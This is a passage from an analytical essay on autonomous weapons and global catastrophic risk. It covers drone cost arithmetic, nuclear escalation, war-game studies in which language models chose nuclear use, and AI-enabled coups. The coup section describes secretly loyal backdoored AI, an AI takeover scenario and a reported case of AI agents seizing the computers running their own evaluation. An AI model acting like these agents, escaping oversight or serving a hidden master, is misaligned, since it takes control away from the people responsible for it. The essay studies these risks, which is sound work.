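The next barrier is supply. The chapter cites a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade, and an estimate that shops sold about five million consumer drones in 2020. Very small drones would be easier to mass-produce, but Maas and colleagues doubt that such drones could do much more than reconnaissance, because they lack the power, range and carrying capacity to kill. An attacker would also have to bring the weapons within reach of their victims.

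The researchers consider several replies. One drone could carry a weapon that kills dozens or thousands, but the supply of those weapons would then become the limit. A government that feared defeat by an equally strong rival might expand production very quickly, and in 2020 US Navy planners were already discussing attacks by up to a million drones. Prices might also fall. None of these replies deals with delivery. The researchers also think armed forces would treat swarms as an addition to nuclear weapons, not a replacement.

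In their online summary, Maas and colleagues call swarms "uncompetitive" with existing means of mass destruction. But they think that a swarm carrying chemical or biological weapons could do far more harm, depending on the payload, and that the use of autonomous weapons for genocide or mass repression needs more study.

### How many devices a catastrophe would take

A short calculation shows how far apart the thresholds are. If each device can kill at most one person, then

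$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{deaths} \times \text{price of each device}}{\text{chance that a device succeeds}}$$

The table assumes that one device in ten succeeds and leaves out the cost of delivery.

| Deaths | Devices needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | $10 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 10 million | 100 million | $100 million | $10 billion | $50 billion |
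| 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 8 billion | $8 billion | $800 billion | $4 trillion |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 82 billion | $82 billion | $8.2 trillion | $41 trillion |

The success rate is a guess, and it affects the figures as much as the price does. Every figure would be a fifth as large if half of the devices succeeded, and ten times as large if one in a hundred did.

If each device cost $500, killing a tenth of humanity would cost more than the roughly $2.7 trillion that the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. At $1 each, many governments could afford it. An attacker with Turchin's budget of $100 billion could spend up to about $1.20 per device and still kill everyone, $12.50 and kill a tenth of humanity, or $1,000 and kill 10 million people. His one-dollar condition is therefore necessary only for extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could happen at much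 higher prices.

Battlefield drones cost far more than a dollar. In early 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year for roughly $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each. The onboard computer alone in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars.

Turchin expects mass production to close the gap. He uses a standard estimate that a thousandfold increase in output cuts unit cost sevenfold, or about 18% for every doubling. At that rate, a $500 drone would cost $100 once output had grown about 300 times, so Aguirre's price is conceivable, but it would cost $1 only after output had grown about 4 billion times. A one-dollar weapon would have to be a different and much smaller kind of device, which Maas and colleagues think could do little more than surveillance. Turchin's forecasts have also been too high. He cited a projection that people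 would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021, more than ten times the estimate for 2020.

Output is a tighter limit than money. At 4.5 million a year, making 8 billion drones would take almost 1,800 years. Even if output were a hundred times higher, it would take about 18 years, and an army at war uses up its drones instead of stockpiling them. Delivering them would also be a huge task. Even at 100 grams each, they would weigh 800,000 tonnes in total, and because small drones can't fly far, larger craft would have to carry them to every inhabited region.

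By the same figures, killing a million people would take 10 million devices, only a little over two years of Ukraine's planned purchases. The forecast of 2,000 attack drones in a decade probably referred to larger aircraft, so the comparison is not exact, but production has clearly grown far beyond what Maas and colleagues had in mind. Their argument that supply is too limited is now weak for a million deaths, their own threshold, but still strong for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Other barriers to a million deaths remain, since most of today's drones need an operator and the victims would have to live in several regions of the world.

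### Collapse, recovery and extinction

A war between large states fought with autonomous weapons could plausibly reach the million-death threshold, and perhaps the 10 million threshold if both sides spent years building the weapons. A war on either scale would meet the loose American definition of a global catastrophic risk if it set back civilisation worldwide. Drones with conventional explosives could not kill 10% or 25% of the world's population unless their production, price and delivery all changed radically.

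Society would probably recover from a war in which autonomous weapons were the only weapons of mass killing. Farms, power stations and libraries would mostly survive an attack aimed at people, as Aguirre's point about undamaged territory implies. Hiroshima recovered quickly from much worse physical destruction. Some weapons might remain dangerous for years, as landmines do, and keep people off their land, but this would slow recovery, not prevent it.

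Extinction is much less likely, because drones don't reproduce. A virus that escapes once can infect a billion people, whereas someone has to build and deliver a separate drone for almost every victim. Rodriguez thought that extinction would become more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people were left. An attacker would need six successive waves, each killing nine-tenths of those still alive, to reduce 8.2 billion people to about 8,000. By the later waves, the survivors would be harder to find because they would be scattered over remote islands, forests and mountains, and the factories that made the drones would have no workers.

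Autonomous weapons are therefore better described as a possible contributor to collapse than as a cause of extinction. Turchin and the Cambridge researchers reach roughly this view, though they use different thresholds and disagree about much else. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, calls the weapons a "threat multiplier" because they could make other disasters, such as war between great powers, more likely. They could also add to the harm once such a war began. A country that had lost its electricity and its harvest would find it much harder to restore order if swarms were killing the people who repaired power lines and drove food lorries. Most deaths might then come from hunger, or from nuclear weapons if the war escalated, and a count of drone victims would not include them.

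### What the events of 2026 change

The Zaporizhzhia attack is the most important new evidence against the reassuring half of this verdict. If the Ukrainian account is right, a cheap drone chose a target in a city without an operator, and the mass-destruction argument depends on attacks needing fewer operators. The intended target was civilian, and local officials told reporters that similar drones had been sent against other fuel sites as well as military ones. The habit of attacking civilians could spread even if Russia has no doctrine of exterminating them. But the drone missed its target and killed three people, far fewer than a weapon of mass destruction would, and the price of its onboard computer supports the view that very cheap autonomous weapons are not close.

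The United States is trying to buy autonomous weapons in much larger quantities. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying that the country needs "both quality and quantity". It also cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which helps to explain the urgency. The command is still a concept, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and officials have until October 2027 to plan how to create it. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that an internal memo set nearer deadlines exactly two months after Hegseth's announcement. These plans weaken the supply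 barrier, but they are not a posture aimed at civilians, so Turchin's fourth condition does not hold in the United States.

Defences are also improving, but slowly. Ukraine's interceptor drones can carry out much of an interception on their own once an operator gives the order. In November Hegseth issued guidance to speed up the approval of anti-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the approval process as historically lengthy. Soldiers and military bases will probably benefit first. Turchin was worried about everyone else, and nothing announced in 2026 would protect a large civilian population from a swarm.

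Treaty talks in November produced no binding limits, so restraint still depends mainly on national policy. Some weapons need only a change of policy to become fully autonomous. If a government made that change across a stock of several million drones, the number of operators would almost immediately stop limiting their use. That would be a reason to reassess the lower thresholds. The warning signs that autonomous weapons could kill a tenth of humanity would be a lethal device that costs less than about $12 and factories that make hundreds of millions of them a year.

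## Autonomous weapons, escalation and nuclear war

Autonomous weapons could do more harm by helping to start a nuclear war than by killing people directly. Maas and colleagues thought drone swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, but saw a significantly higher potential for one from combining military AI with nuclear weapons. The danger is escalation, in which each side responds to the other with greater force until one uses a nuclear weapon.

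### How a local clash could climb

Suppose two nuclear-armed states patrol a disputed strait with armed drone boats that can fire without an operator's approval. Losing a boat costs money but kills no one, so each government sends its boats closer to the other's coast than it would send a crewed ship. The boats therefore meet more often, and eventually the software on one of them misclassifies a sudden turn as an attack and opens fire.

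A human captain might have waited or radioed the other side, but the boats exchange fire within seconds, and several sink before any commander understands what is happening. Each navy had tested its software against its own boats and perhaps against a guess at the enemy's, but could not test it against the enemy's real software, which is secret.

Automatic rules can combine badly, as happened with two booksellers' pricing software in 2011. One seller's software priced a biology book just below the rival's copy, while the rival's software set its price about 27% above the first seller's. Each change triggered another until the book's price passed $23 million.

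Force can grow in the same way. If one side answers each attack with $a$ times the force it received, and the other with $b$ times, the fighting grows whenever $ab > 1$. A cautious navy with $a = 0.9$ that tests its boats against one another will find that every clash dies out, because $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Against a rival with $b = 1.3$, the product is 1.17, and force grows almost fivefold after ten rounds in which each side responds once. Political leaders have ten hours to stop the fighting over those ten rounds if each takes an hour, but only 50 seconds if each takes five seconds.

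The rest of the escalation depends on human decisions. One government sends crewed ships to protect its remaining boats, and sailors die. Neither leader can easily tell a software fault from a deliberate attack. Founders Pledge also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which might lead officers to accept a computer's assessment that the enemy attacked deliberately. If one side then bombs radars or command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, the other may fear losing its nuclear weapons and use them first.

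No known crisis has followed this path to the end, and leaders may find it easier to hold back when a loss involves no deaths. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed weapons might therefore cause more clashes but make each one less likely to escalate. Nobody has good figures for either effect, but if each clash were a third as likely to escalate, the total risk would rise by two-thirds with five times as many clashes and fall by a third with only twice as many.

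### Six ways AI could affect nuclear command

Nuclear command and control includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the communications, the weapons, and the people who analyse warnings, make decisions and carry out orders. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI in, around or against these systems could make nuclear war more likely, only some of which involve autonomous weapons.

| Where AI comes in | How it could lead to nuclear use | Kind of system |
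|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | Software launches on a false alarm, or draws up target lists that nobody checks | An autonomous weapon if it can launch and choose targets by itself, otherwise decision support |
| The pace of a crisis | Leaders have less time to think, or believe they have | Autonomous weapons, decision support and early warning |
| Systems around nuclear command | A fault spreads from a power grid, an intelligence network or a vehicle that carries warheads | Mostly support systems |
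| Information | False or confusing reports mislead leaders | Disinformation tools, which can corrupt decision support and early warning |
| Cyberattack | Hackers using AI disrupt nuclear command, or seem to be trying to | Hacking tools |
| The nuclear balance | Drones and sensors find hidden missiles or submarines, so a first strike looks more likely to succeed | Autonomous weapons if the drones are armed, otherwise surveillance |

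The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if officers had switched it on during a crisis, its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators remained in the chain. Some American commentators have called for a version that uses AI, but senior US defence officials have rejected the idea, and Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in it. They also report that developers have too few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train the software.

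Leaders who believe a rival can strike at machine speed may feel pressure to shorten their own procedures to keep up, even if the rival's AI does not work. Armed drones add to this pressure, as does any software that produces recommendations faster than officers can check them.

Autonomous weapons matter most directly to the nuclear balance. States hide some of their nuclear forces, often in submarines, so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. Cheap naval drones that followed those submarines might tempt their owner to strike first. They might also frighten the other side into firing early, because a drone following a submarine looks much the same whether it is spying or preparing to attack.

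A third party could use information attacks or cyberattacks to set two nuclear states against each other, which Maas and colleagues call *catalytic* escalation. They distinguish it from *intentional* escalation, where a state knowingly escalates for advantage, *inadvertent* escalation, where leaders act on wrong information, and *accidental* escalation, where human and machine failures combine without any properly informed decision to launch. A state could also misread a cyberattack. China has missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an attack on the networks that support its conventional missiles might look like an attack on its nuclear forces. This mistake is less likely with Britain, because its nuclear command supports no conventional operations.

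Several of these dangers would remain even if every state gave up autonomous weapons. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls the integration of AI into nuclear command the most serious long-term risk in her subject. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that several countries already use decision-support systems on the battlefield. An assessment of autonomous weapons should therefore count only the risk the weapons themselves add, mainly by speeding up clashes and threatening hidden nuclear forces.

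### What happened when language models played war games

Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, but they can put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models this way and found that most escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. These models are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

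In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model led a nuclear-armed state in a crisis, such as a dispute over resources or a threat to the regime's survival. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

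At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The table covers each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of the game it played against itself, but the win rates exclude that game.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
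|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more willing to use nuclear weapons. Without a deadline, it rarely went beyond nuclear posturing and lost every game against the other models, but with one it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have greatly overestimated its restraint. Payne notes, however, that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

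The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats or attacks. The models sometimes fought less intensely, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

All-out war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2 that random accidents turned into all-out war. These accidents could only replace a model's action with a more extreme one, which pushed the results towards escalation. A critical forum post took its mocking title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, from these cases. The ratio is correct, but three events are too few to support a general conclusion.

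The press coverage also confused two findings. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the 95% figure to threats. In Payne's results, at least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. Separately, at least one side used a tactical weapon in 95% of games.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also had AI models play a war game about two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They say that researchers don't yet know where AI escalation comes from and should find out. The wording of the game may produce part of it. In at least one of Payne's scenarios, for example, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again.

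*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, was a far larger test than Payne's and used single questions instead of games. It started from 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 questions, and each of eight models answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose nuclear use more than 2% of the time, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

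Nuclear use occurred in 95% of games but under 2% of answers partly because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because the games had winners and losers and let hostility build up.

The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models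 received the same history of a crisis between two invented countries, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these games provide evidence about language models but very little about human leaders. They also offer a plausible reason for the escalation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their threats being believed, and they express their doubts in private meetings that are absent from the models' training data.

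None of these models controlled a weapon, and a drone's targeting software works very differently from a chatbot. The experiments are therefore mostly relevant to decision support. They give an armed force good reason to test an AI adviser repeatedly, under deadlines and with different instructions, before officers rely on it. They can't provide a probability of nuclear war, since nobody knows how much weight a real leader would give the advice. Jensen and colleagues didn't compare the models with human experts, so their results don't show whether people would have done better.

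### The case for automation

People also make mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed that an attacking aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers showed it climbing. A machine would not have been afraid, and an uncrewed ship could have waited, because nobody aboard would have died if the threat had been real. But machines fail too. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British jet as an enemy missile, and its crew, who had little time to question the system, allowed it to fire, killing both airmen.

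In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet early-warning satellites to signal that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Better software might have recognised the sunlight, and Petrov would not have had to guess.

Fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean less risk, because officers may become more willing to act on the alarms that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real surprise attack has a 0.1% chance each year, that the warning system would certainly detect it, and that the system also gives a serious false alarm once every ten years. About 99% of its alarms are then false. If new software cut false alarms to one a century, about 91% of alarms would still be false. If officers would have acted on 1% of the false alarms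 under the old system, the chance of a mistaken launch was 0.1% a year. If the system's better record led them to act on 20% of the false alarms under the new one, that chance would double to 0.2%.

The benefit of automation therefore depends on whether officers keep checking its output. Software that sorts radar data and leaves people more time to decide would probably make nuclear war less likely, but the risk might rise if officers have learned to obey the software.

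Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. A weapon that fires without permission can hit friendly forces or start a war its owner doesn't want, and a ruler who fears a coup is unlikely to give control of missiles to a system that a programmer could alter. States with well-hidden submarines also have little need for automatic retaliation, because the submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later. Automatic retaliation is more attractive to a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can respond. Perimeter's defenders argue that it made the Soviet Union safer, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

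### What the promises of human control cover

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have promised, in varying words, to keep people in charge of any decision to use them. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) gave the same count in December. The other two are Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. This doesn't amount to a promise of human control, though the law may be referring to officers with orders given in advance and not to software.

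These promises address only part of the first row of the earlier table. A president who orders a strike because an AI system has wrongly reported an attack has still kept the promise, and so has a general who takes 20 seconds to approve a software-generated list of targets. The promises also don't restrict conventional drones that follow nuclear submarines or fire at one another in a disputed strait, although those are the main ways autonomous weapons could start the escalation.

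Other states would find the promises hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a computer or an officer sends the launch order, and no nuclear power will let a rival read its command software. A government could also change the software overnight. Three partial checks seem feasible:

- States could describe the physical steps that only a person can perform, such as turning a key, and show visiting inspectors that no cable or radio link bypasses them. This would reveal less than opening the software.
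- They could state a minimum time for human review, which would at least expose procedures that leave people a few seconds.
- Each could plant false warnings in its own exercises and publish how often officers rejected them. Rivals would have reason to doubt the figures, but the state itself would learn whether its officers were really exercising judgement.

None of these would detect a determined cheat. However, a state has its own strong interest in preventing an unwanted launch, so it has less reason to cheat on this promise than on a warhead limit.

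### From nuclear war to collapse

Nuclear war is the most plausible way for autonomous weapons to contribute to the collapse of civilisation, because its effects could reach far beyond the countries that fought. Maas and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, who recalled plans from around 1960 with projected deaths of as many as 600 million, about a fifth of everyone then alive. That figure excluded the effects of smoke. Some climate scientists now calculate that even 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim sunlight worldwide. In one estimate, Chinese and American harvests of maize and wheat would fall by 20% to 40% for about five years, and as many as 2 billion people could face starvation.

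Other modellers expect milder effects, and much would depend on whether governments shared grain or banned exports. If the higher estimates are right, a regional war could kill more than a tenth of humanity and cut food production by a third, which would meet two of the conditions for collapse suggested earlier. It might not meet the others, because a five-year famine could end without half of all states failing for decades. A war between Russia and the United States would be much more likely to meet all of them.

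Even then, the earlier evidence on recovery suggests that survivors would probably rebuild, so most nuclear wars would be global catastrophes but not existential ones. In a hypothetical case where the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and autonomous weapons raise it by a tenth, to 1.1%, the chance of war over 50 years rises from 39.5% to 42.5%. If an average war killed 500 million people, the increase would add 15 million expected deaths. If a war had a 30% chance of causing collapse and a collapse had a 5% chance of being permanent, the increase would add about 0.045 percentage points of existential risk. The effect of autonomous weapons on the risk of nuclear war therefore deserves attention mainly because so many people might die.

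A nuclear crisis could become irreversible within minutes. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15. Officers need time to confirm the warning, and sending orders takes time too, so a president who wants to launch before the missiles land may have less than ten minutes to decide. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. By comparison, President Kennedy and his advisers had 13 days to deal with the Cuban Missile Crisis.

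The first nuclear launch wouldn't make collapse certain, because leaders could still stop after one explosion or ten, and the famine would depend on how many cities burned. But they would have to negotiate while their communications were failing and each feared a larger attack. They would have a much better chance of stopping the escalation before any launch, and a better chance still before the first clash. Governments would have had years to decide whether the boats could fire without an operator's permission, but commanders in the strait would have 50 seconds to act once the firing began.

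## Autonomous weapons and the permanent seizure of power

Autonomous weapons are most likely to cause an irreversible loss without mass death by helping a group seize power permanently. The group might kill few people and still be impossible to remove, so the lasting damage would come from its staying in power. By comparison, most people would probably survive a massacre by drones, and survivors of a nuclear war could probably rebuild.

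### Soldiers who refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, and those people have sometimes refused. In August 1991 hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of elite units refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other units carried out the massacre, and the government imprisoned him.

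Soldiers may refuse an order to attack a crowd out of conscience or fear of a later trial, but an autonomous weapon cannot. A drone like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia would attack a crowd instead of a petrol station if someone loaded a different target profile. Very simple software is therefore enough to remove the soldier's power to refuse, although the rest of the argument about seizing power depends on much more advanced AI.

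Suppose a coup needs 20 army units and each commander has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If the units are instead machines running the same software, with a 10% chance that the software blocks the order, the chance that all 20 obey is 90%. The difference is smaller in practice, because commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning.

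Shared software could also work against a usurper. If its developers had programmed it to reject orders to attack the country's own parliament, and nobody could remove that limit, none of the 20 units would carry out such an order. The outcome therefore depends largely on who can change the software.

### How people could use AI to take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than humans would let a small group, or even one person, overthrow a government, including an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects the most likely plotters. They point out that even dictators now need military personnel and civil servants. If AI could do those jobs, a ruler could rule without their consent.

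The danger would build up in stages. Armed forces and ministries would first hand over work to AI, perhaps because it is cheaper or because a rival has done so. A few people would then gain control of the AI systems and eventually use them to take power. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways control could become so concentrated.

- *Open loyalty.* A head of state or another leader has the AI workforce built to obey him personally, whatever the law requires.
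- *Secret loyalty.* Someone trains an AI system to serve a hidden master. It behaves normally in tests, the armed forces adopt it, and it acts for that master when the time comes.
- *Exclusive access.* A few officials or executives keep for themselves AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking. They use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

Davidson described three routes to power in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025). Autonomous weapons play a different role in each.

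| Route | What happens | What autonomous weapons add |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Plotters turn existing armed forces against the government | They need control of the software, not the support of officers |
| Self-built hard power | A private group develops its own AI-controlled forces | It can build an army without recruiting one |
| Autocratisation | An elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances | The leader can suppress protests even if the police and army object |

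Of the routes to seizing power, a military coup depends most directly on autonomous weapons and is the hardest to foresee. A government not planning a coup may buy the weapons for ordinary defence and leave them to a less scrupulous successor, whereas a private army would need factories and test ranges that the authorities could notice. Autocratisation can advance far without any weapons, as elected leaders have shown by filling courts with their supporters, so autonomous weapons would matter mainly near the end of that process.

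Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several groups of stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. One weakness is that these proposals rely heavily on the cooperation of the people most likely to stage a coup. A head of state who sets the principles can change them, so courts, legislatures and the projects' own staff would need enough access to notice such changes.

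Buying from several providers helps only if no single provider's machines could win by themselves. Suppose each provider has an independent 5% chance of having been corrupted. An army with one provider then has a 5% chance of being disloyal. With three equal providers, the chance that at least two are corrupt is only about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14%. If a third of the machines would be enough to take the capital, using three providers almost triples the risk.

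### A supplier that refused

A company that supplies software for autonomous weapons can still refuse to let it be used, even if no soldier is left to refuse orders. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use the AI company Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

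Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not oppose such weapons in principle. He said that they might be important for national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. The company's main objection was therefore that the weapons might make mistakes. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd objects to the order itself, and more reliable software would not resolve that objection.

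In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the supplier has a right to insist on such a condition.

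The dispute is evidence that a supplier can refuse openly, but also that refusing can be expensive and that a government can turn to a competitor. This complicates the advice to use several providers, because doing so protects a government from one corrupt company but also makes it easier to replace one with scruples. A company also has to object earlier than a soldier, who can refuse when he sees whom he has been ordered to shoot. It has to object before it hands over the software, when the eventual target may be unknown, and it may be unable to withdraw the software afterwards.

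### If AI systems took power for themselves

A person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a person couldn't easily use other people to control the AI at the same time, so the coup would make it much easier for AI systems with their own goals to take over. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that AI systems could also take over without a human plotter.

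Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what its designers intend, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. In the lecture text he published with Wiblin, he defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He says the risk of a takeover within three years is high. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the odds would be about even.

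He says these are subjective opinions, not based on a model or a set of comparable cases. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By mid-November, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the one-year risk as closer to 10% than to 1%. He had been struck by AI's progress in mathematics and computer science, and by reports that AI was speeding up its own development. New evidence is a good reason to change an estimate, but it is hard for an assessor to rely on one that changes this much in two months.

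Wiblin's introduction lists four advantages that Christiano thinks AI systems would have over people: drones and robots, hacking, politics and persuasion, and new kinds of weapon. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports from the second lecture that AI might commandeer robots and other physical infrastructure, so it would not have to build an army if people had already built one.

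The takeover Christiano describes could begin without any of these machines. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion about whether the culprit was AI, a technology company or the government itself. Christiano also compares a takeover to the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing used only software to gain control of the computers running their own evaluation. According to Wiblin's summary, the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely.

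The argument depends more on robots for keeping power than for seizing it. An AI system would need technicians to supply its computers with electricity, cooling and repairs, and guards to stop people from walking into a data centre and switching it off. Human allies in these roles could change their minds, so the system would still be checked, as rulers have been, by its dependence on other people's cooperation. Armed robots would remove that check, though other robots would have to keep the power on. A world without autonomous weapons would therefore still be exposed to Christiano's scenario, but people would have more chances to reverse a takeover.

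Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover or soon after it, if the new rulers did not keep the planet habitable. A human dictatorship is therefore a better example of a loss without mass death.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares much of Christiano's alarm, suspects that many people won't believe an incident like the Hugging Face attack could snowball. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) also lists several better ways the scenario could end. For instance, the AI might reach its target score and stop seeking further control, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

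The other reply, Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), is about armed force. Steckler takes the hacking incidents seriously but doubts that they are early versions of a military overthrow. He quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who suggests that a swarm of rogue AI agents might first gain control of an AI company when governments and armed forces already depended fully on its systems. The disagreement is largely about that dependence, because an army that can still fight with its AI switched off would be much harder to overthrow. Steckler recommends working now on the dangers of poorly controlled military AI, since many of the same remedies would help against a takeover and officials are more likely to accept them.

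### Could such a regime last?

Seizing power is much easier than locking it in permanently. Obedient weapons deal directly with only two of the threats that a locked-in regime would have to survive: disobedience and armed rivals.

Historically, the greatest danger to a dictator has probably come from his own circle. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. If a dictatorship has a 20% chance of falling each century, as assumed earlier, and autonomous weapons remove two-thirds of that risk, its chance of lasting 1,000 years rises from about 11% to about 50%. But the remaining risk of nearly 7% a century is still more than 900 times too high for the dictatorship to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

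Obedient weapons might not even end plots from within. A general who wants to overthrow a dictator needs other officers to join him, but an engineer with access to the right software might be able to act alone. A ruler with a robot army would have fewer people to fear, but each of them would be more dangerous to him. He would also grow old, and his successors might have different aims. Only a regime that had handed its aims to advanced AI, as Finnveden and colleagues describe, could hope to avoid both insider threats and changes of aim at succession.

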